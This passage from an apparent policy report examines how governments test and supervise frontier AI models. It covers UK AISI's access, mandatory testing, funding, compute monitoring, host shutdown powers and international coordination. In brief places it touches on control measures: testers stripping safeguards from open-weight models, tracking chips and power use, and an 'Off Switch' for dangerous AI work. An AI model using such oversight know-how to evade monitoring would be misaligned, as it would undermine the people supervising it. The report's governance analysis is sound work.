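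This gives American officials the earliest view of the leading models and a say over who else can examine them, but it does not guarantee that they will use either for safety. In February the US government pressed Anthropic to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. RUSI also worries that without a shared standard, each company has to negotiate access alone, and that a company already on a government blacklist has little power to refuse.

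Britain is home to one frontier developer, Google DeepMind. Parliament could require it to open its London laboratories to inspectors, who would learn a lot about Gemini. But Google decides where the weights are kept and which staff work on them, and it could move both abroad if an inspection became too burdensome.

### Making tests compulsory

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 report by writing that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 British election, but UK AISI still relied on developers' consent two years later.

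Since 2023, China has required companies offering generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register if their service could influence public opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so it is a better example of how to enforce a test than of what to test for. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025 that developers put advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment or be fined at least $1 million a day.

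A British law would stop companies from choosing which models to submit. It could also require every developer to provide a version without safeguards, which would make results comparable. But it would cover only models offered in Britain, and a company could launch elsewhere first or withhold a model from Britain, as Meta has withheld some models from the EU. A request like the one the White House made in September would also leave an American company facing conflicting demands from two governments. In June, Anthropic obeyed the American government within hours.

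A narrower law might work better. Britain could require a test before a model is used in the health service, the electricity grid or a bank. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to comply, and officials would have time to find a substitute if a company refused. The law would not protect the country from criminals who use unapproved models.

### Would building models produce better inspectors?

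Training a large model teaches engineers things that are hard to learn from outside, such as how abilities appear during training, how a developer might hide a weak result by choosing a favourable test, and how easily extra training removes safeguards. Some of these engineers could later work as inspectors. This is probably the best argument that projects like Apertus help governments supervise AI.

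Public computers also help, especially with open-weight models. When a Chinese developer publishes a model, UK AISI needs nobody's permission to download it, strip out its safeguards and test it, but it needs enough chips to run it. Britain's public computers are therefore useful for supervision even if nobody trains a frontier model on them. They help less with closed models, whose weights normally stay on the developer's servers. To test those, the institute mainly needs a secure place to run the simulated networks that a model attacks, as it discovered in July.

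A domestic developer is also easier to supervise than a foreign one, because the government can write inspection rights into its grants. But the models a country can inspect this way are rarely the ones that threaten it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The country's national teams can't reach that threshold on their government chips in any useful time, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it.

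UK AISI is the strongest evidence that a country can test frontier models without building them. It hired people who had worked at the leading companies before Britain had a sovereign AI fund. But national AI developers want to hire the same people. In 2025 the institute advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but modest for a start-up with private investors, let alone OpenAI.

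Governments also spend far more on building than on testing.

| Country | Testing and safety | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About £66 million a year for UK AISI | About £225 million for the Bristol supercomputer, and £1.1 billion for AI hardware in the 2026 plan |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years for its safety institute | C$2 billion over five years |
| India | ₹20 crore for the "safe and trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission | About ₹4,560 crore from the same mission |

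Canada's 2024 budget gave 40 times as much money to compute as to the country's safety institute. In India the ratio is more than 200 to 1, and much of the safety money goes to research on subjects such as bias and deepfakes rather than tests of frontier models. Britain is the exception, but even there the hardware plan would cost as much as running UK AISI for almost 17 years.

A government could expand testing a great deal without giving up much compute. Moving 2 per cent of Canada's compute money to the safety institute would add C$40 million and nearly double the institute's budget. The ratios do not prove neglect, because testing mostly costs salaries and will always be cheaper than a data centre. techUK complains that British defence has more than 400 AI initiatives under way, while the bodies able to test them are too fragmented and poorly resourced for the volume of purchases. A few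 dozen more testers would probably be more useful to a military buyer than another thousand chips.

### When the owner is also the inspector

A government that pays for a national model has an interest in the model's success, and a bad safety result could embarrass the minister who chose it. South Korea's science ministry runs the national model contest, and the country's safety institute is part of a research body under the same ministry. India's safety institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, which also supplied Sarvam's chips. In Britain, the Cabinet Office both announced a sovereign AI investment and spoke for UK AISI in the autumn of 2026.

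Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened its safety work. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, a parliamentary inquiry found that the industry had captured its regulators, and Japan set up a separate authority in 2012.

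No comparable failure has come to light in national AI programmes, and most of their models are too weak to cause a comparable accident. UK AISI also has the advantage of mainly testing foreign companies in which the British state owns no stake, but it has a different reason to be lenient, because those companies can deny it access. So far it does not seem to have softened its findings. It published the July incident, which was embarrassing for both Anthropic and itself, a month before it missed Mythos 5.1. No public evidence connects the two events.

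The conflict between owning a model and testing it would become serious if a state-backed developer reached the frontier. A government could reduce it by putting the tester under a different minister from the developer, guaranteeing the tester's budget for several years, and letting it publish without the owner's approval. These steps would be easier to take while the national model is still weak than after ministers have committed billions to it.

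### What the host of a data centre can inspect or stop

Turobov (2025), in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, argues that control of infrastructure and data gives a state the legal and technical basis to audit algorithms. This is true of an open-weight model on a hospital's own servers, which testers can copy, query and alter, but much less true of a closed model in the same building, which an inspector can test only with the supplier's software and usually the supplier's help. A contractual right to inspect works wherever the model is hosted.

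A host government can learn a good deal about large training runs without seeing inside them. It can require operators to report their customers, count the chips and read the electricity meters. Under the assumptions used earlier for Blackwell chips, a run of 10^26 operations takes:

10^26 ÷ (2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 1.1 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 32 million chip-hours

On 10,000 chips, such a training run would take more than four months and draw a little over 20 megawatts. An operator would find it hard to hide a customer using that much power from a government that asked. Officials could not tell from the power use what the model was learning, or even whether the customer was training one, because a busy chatbot service can use as many chips. A developer could also split the training between countries, though this would slow it somewhat.

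A host government can stop training or inference by ordering the operator to shut down or by cutting off the electricity. Stopping training delays the developer, but engineers save copies of the model during training and can resume from the last one wherever they have enough chips. Stopping inference has even less effect on the model, since the company can answer requests from another country. The host has the most power when the developer has no other site that could do the same work, and few middle powers host a site large enough for that. The UAE may come closest, but if it switched off OpenAI's machines in Abu Dhabi over a safety dispute, the US government could refuse licences for the chips that the campus still needs.

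## Do national programmes help or hinder international safety coordination?

A government that cuts the power to a dangerous training run stops it only until the developer finds enough chips in another country. Firm limits on frontier AI therefore require several governments to act together. They would need common test methods, a way to warn one another about incidents, limits that cover every frontier developer, and a way to check that developers comply. Extra national programmes make some of these easier to achieve and others much harder.

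### Four tasks for governments

Two institutes can get very different results from the same model if they use different methods. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing an attack on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a 10 per cent success rate, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Common methods remove such disagreements, so more countries can share the work. If five developers each release six important models a year, ten institutes testing every model separately would carry out 300 rounds of tests, but they would need only 30 if they divided the models among themselves.

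Incident warnings are easiest to organise through one office. Ten states would need 45 arrangements to exchange warnings in pairs, but only ten if each reported to the same office. Extra developers are a bigger problem than extra states, because each one is another place where an incident can happen and another team that may prefer not to report it. A ministry that has paid for a model may want to hide an accident for political or military reasons as well as commercial ones.

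Common limits are much more sensitive to numbers. One publisher outside an agreement to delay dangerous open models can defeat it, and a pause in training requires each state to trust all the others. Suppose that every state is 95 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the rest. In an agreement between two states, each can be 95 per cent sure of its rival. With six, the chance that all five others are pausing is:

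0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A government that had to be 80 per cent sure a pause would hold would join one among five states but not one among six. Only states that could reach the frontier of AI development count towards these numbers, so a promise from Switzerland would matter very little at present.

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are to verify a pause in AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means needed to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, built before anyone decides to use them. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and think uncontrolled superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. A government that finds this too pessimistic could still want the Off Switch, because the same monitoring would help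 against terrorism.

National computing programmes give inspectors more sites to visit, but the number is manageable. Richardson and colleagues counted 775 projects outside the United States, while the International Atomic Energy Agency already covers more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Domestic chipmaking would be a greater obstacle. Nearly all advanced AI chips now come from a few suppliers, so inspectors could begin with their sales records. If Europe and India made their own chips as China does, inspectors would have more records to reconcile, and more governments could falsify them.

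### The network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has made the most progress, though only on test methods. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members, although India has its own safety institute.

In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from its name. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The United States had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, now CAISI, and Britain had replaced the word with "security" in the name of its institute.

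The network's members have tested models together several times. In a 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same kinds of test on one of Meta's open models and found that small differences in method changed the results. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as leaders of a later exercise on safeguards in different languages, and Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. It does not list the United States. Singapore, Japan and Britain also led an exercise on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. That exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025).

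The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first joint guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), when members met in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice for outside testers, which includes how to choose a test, which settings to record so that others can compare results, and how hard to push a model to show its full ability. Ten members that follow it should be able to avoid the mismatch between 10 and 65 per cent.

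Individual members have also published advice on harder questions. Canada's institute advises testers to be as open as possible about their methods but to withhold jailbreaks and data on biological or cyber weapons. The French institute recommends that testers with little time or money begin with light tests and go deeper only where they find signs of a problem. This advice is useful to countries such as Kenya that could not afford an institute like Britain's.

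All this is voluntary, and the network neither sets limits on models nor inspects developers. National interests have affected it mainly through the US government. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in February that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for sound measurement (NIST, 2026). National models seem to have made little difference, since a country needs testers, but not its own model, to contribute.

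### The G7 and its trusted partners

G7 leaders met in Evian on 15 June 2026, three days after Lutnick's order against Anthropic. That night several delegations pressed Lutnick to exempt some "trusted partners", according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). One diplomatic source thought the partners could be countries or companies.

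The leaders did not adopt the scheme. They approved nine joint statements, none of them on AI alone. In a single paragraph of the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they ask finance ministers and central bankers to go on discussing AI's risks and opportunities, and a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information. Elsewhere they call on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but that passage is about energy and other commodities. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a further promise of common standards for assessing models, but that promise is not in the growth statement.

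President Macron announced a larger plan when the summit closed. A number of democracies would build a platform to set common standards for frontier models and share information about security, with a ministers' meeting in September (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron, 2026). One aim was to keep the models away from authoritarian regimes, so China would be excluded from the platform. At a lunch that day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an alliance led by the United States to set AI rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports Canadian support but no binding result.

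Sovereignty aims were most obvious in the guest list for the G7 lunch. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, names the heads of Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia. Having a national AI company got each country an extra seat, but nobody has shown that it got them anything else. Bitter thinks the other G7 members intend to pursue independence and cooperation together. Ursula von der Leyen argued for both that month. She proposed laws to reduce reliance on American technology, then told the lunch that Europe's use of the best models was in both sides' interest (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

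The follow-up has been slow. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still talking to G7 counterparts about setting up an international safety organisation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). When G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October, four months after Evian, a high-level expert group was still only an option (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). The meeting produced a chair's statement on the safety of frontier AI, which commits the other ministers to less than a text they had all signed would.

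The United States has set up a "trusted partner" programme that gives chosen companies early access to the strongest models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported in September that the companies were confused about the programme. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that in mid-October outsiders still could not tell whether the unpublished American testing framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies can hardly plan joint pre-release tests without knowing this.

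### The United Nations and the AI summits

The UN has the widest membership but the least influence over developers. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended. The main result was the summary, which the two chairs wrote and no state had to sign. Its recurring themes include infrastructure, human rights, child protection and unequal access to AI. Many delegations evidently cared more about gaining access to AI than about limiting the most powerful models, which is a reasonable priority for countries that have very little AI.

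The United States has resisted giving the UN a larger role. In February it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, while 117 voted in favour. The panel could still help, because it gives governments without their own experts an account of the risks that no single company or state controls. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) proposes using the panel's work to plan the second Global Dialogue. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also calls for the UN to build shared evidence, but argues that incident monitoring and emergency channels between governments cannot work without the United States and its companies.

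The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 has moved away from limits on frontier models. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. In Paris the next year, Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration. At the latest summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries and organisations, including Britain, the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Sovereignty shaped this meeting more than the others. India used it to show off its national models, and the American delegation to sell American technology.

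The September talks between Presidents Trump and Xi may matter more for a pause than any of these forums. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two governments discussed AI during Xi's three-day visit to the White House. No middle power took part. Agreement is difficult even between two parties with much in common. The same article reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to a deal earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models, but did not conclude it.

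### Would fewer programmes make agreement easier?

Roussel and colleagues' model of a race between two states gives a more exact reason to worry about late entrants. It divides the possible situations into four "worlds", depending on how close the states are and how bad they think a loss of control would be.

| World | What the leader does | What the other state does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
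| Trust | Pauses if it expects the other to | Pauses if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races, hoping to overtake |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

Diplomacy helps most in the Trust world, where both sides want a pause and each needs reassurance. Preemption is most likely when the two sides are almost level. A new programme can do harm in the Subversion world even if it is some way behind, because it may see the leaders' pause as its only chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues assume only two players because computing power and talent are concentrated. A successful sovereign frontier programme would make that assumption less accurate.

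Separate programmes could also bring more secrecy. The British group planning a sovereign frontier model includes several defence contractors. If the model had military uses, officials would have a reason to classify its test results and accidents. Institutes in other countries could not learn from classified results or accidents.

Incompatible rules are already a problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, while South Korea's safety duties begin at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is subject to the European duties but not the Korean ones. Developers can cope with two thresholds, but to set a common limit, governments must agree on which models it covers, and each government with a national developer has a reason to set the threshold just above the computation used to train that developer's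 models.

Abiri argues that the language of an AI race has left international coordination with toothless declarations. The meetings of 2026 fit that description, but it is harder to blame middle powers for it. If Canada, South Korea and Switzerland had all cancelled their programmes in January, the US government would still have opposed the UN panel and still had China as a rival. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is mainly about the division between those two countries.

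### What capability has bought in talks

Supporters of national programmes argue that a country with no AI programme of its own is easy to ignore. The clearest evidence comes from nuclear weapons. In 1946 the US Congress ended nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to make the wartime bomb. Britain then tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress allowed the US to share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress", and only Britain qualified. The agreement the two countries signed that summer is still in force.

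Satellite navigation is a less alarming example. The United States at first objected to Europe's Galileo, partly because its planned signal would have overlapped with one that American forces meant to use. In 2004 the two sides agreed on compatible signals. Europe gave some ground, but it helped write the technical standard because it was about to have its own satellites.

No national AI model has produced a comparable result yet. China comes closest, since its developers are only months behind American ones and the US government has agreed to talk. But China's economy and army would get it a hearing whatever models it had.

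Among middle powers, Britain is the best candidate for a country whose national programme may have helped coordination. The White House reversed its request that American companies withhold new models from UK AISI. The Straits Times describes the change as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work, but gives no cause. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) calls it a big win for Britain, which was preparing to push for international regulation. British lobbying probably helped, and lobbyists could cite the institute's skill. But Britain's asset was a testing team, and the same team had not won it an exemption in June.

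A country's skill in writing standards can matter as much as its skill in building models. India was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, an earlier international forum, but Singh and Sengupta find that India lacks the institutions to influence international technical standards. Giving Indian start-ups more chips would not create those institutions.

Rewarding countries for building also encourages others to build, a drawback that supporters tend to overlook. The 1958 law showed other allies that the way to get American help was to make a bomb first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered roughly the opposite bargain, with help on civilian nuclear power for states that gave up nuclear weapons. A "trusted partners" scheme could similarly guarantee access to frontier models for countries that agreed not to build rivals to them. At present, a country that abandoned its programme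 would get nothing it could rely on, because the US government can change the terms of access by letter. American unpredictability, itself a response to competition, therefore also leads countries to duplicate each other's work.

### Pooling instead of duplicating

Countries could also build together. The arrangements below differ mainly in who ends up with the weights and who can stop a dangerous project.

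| Arrangement | Approximate cost | Speed | Who holds the weights | Who decides on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national models | Tens or hundreds of millions of dollars each, far more at the frontier | Months to adapt a model, a year or more to train one | Each country or its developer | Each developer, under national law |
| Shared European computing | About €10 billion up to 2027, plus €20 billion planned for gigafactories | Smaller sites already work, gigafactories will take years | Whoever trains a model there | The developer, under EU law |
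| A "CERN for AI" | €30 billion or more over three years in one proposal | Years, including negotiation | The laboratory | A council of member states |
| An "Airbus for AI" | Similar, if it aimed for the frontier | Faster than a laboratory once it exists | The company | Managers, under the law of its home country |
| Joint testing | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Already under way | Developers keep them | Each state, using shared evidence |

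Europe's shared computing saves time as well as money. The Commission plans gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Under the assumptions used earlier for Blackwell chips, one of these could finish a run of 10^26 operations in:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 1.1 × 10^6 seconds, or about 13 days

If 20 countries divided the same chips equally, each would have 5,000 and need almost nine months. No country could use the chips as effectively on its own unless the others lent it their shares.

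EU member states have been much more willing to pool purchases than decisions. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 smaller "AI factories" in 16 countries, which offer supercomputer time and support to researchers and companies. Users of the shared machines train their own models and decide what to do with the weights. This reduces duplicated spending, but it does not reduce the number of developers and may increase it. There is also a small joint modelling project, OpenEuroLLM, in which about 20 universities, companies and computing centres share a budget of roughly €37 million.

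A "CERN for AI" would go further, with one laboratory, one research plan and one set of security rules. Ian Hogarth, who had worried about AI nationalism in a 2018 essay, proposed in 2023 that governments confine the most dangerous research to a single secure facility. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a blueprint for a European version with a budget of €30 billion to €35 billion for its first three years. That three-year budget is about 5 per cent of what the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026, so a single laboratory would have to choose its projects carefully.

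CERN shows that states can share an expensive laboratory for decades. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members, which pay roughly according to national income and have one vote each. The comparison with an AI laboratory fails in two places. First, CERN had no commercial rivals racing to find the same particles, and it could take 14 years to build its largest machine after approving it. Second, its founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. An AI laboratory that published everything would give dangerous abilities to anybody who wanted them, while one that kept its weights secret would have to settle who could use them and what happened when a member left.

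Airbus is a better precedent for building a product together. France and Germany started it in 1970, Spain and Britain joined later, and the partners divided the work among their factories. It delivered its first airliner in 1974 and first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. The partners had time to learn because an airliner can sell for decades with modest updates, whereas an AI model falls behind within months. Airbus also depends on American parts, and it needed American licences to sell aircraft to Iran in 2016. A European AI company running on Nvidia chips would have the same weakness.

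A joint laboratory makes a pause easier to negotiate only if several of its members could have reached the frontier alone, because one party then replaces several. Most middle powers could not reach it alone, so a joint frontier laboratory would probably create a new contender and add a party to any future talks. It might still be worth having if its council could bind every member to a pause and prove that the laboratory had stopped. The council would need to decide in advance who could order a pause, since a unanimity rule would let any one government block it.

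Smaller coalitions can avoid that difficulty. In early June, according to Chan, Canada announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. If the partners stayed with medium-sized open models, they would share the cost of keeping hospitals and ministries running without pushing the leaders to move faster. Each partner could hold its own copy of the models' weights.

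Joint testing is cheaper still and needs no new treaty. The network's nine members other than the United States have between them the whole EU market, Britain's experienced testers and Singapore's work on Asian languages. They could ask every developer for pre-release access on the same terms and share their findings. A company that withheld a model would then risk annoying nine institutes instead of one. If the White House told American companies to refuse, as it did with Britain in September, the nine could still test open-weight models together.
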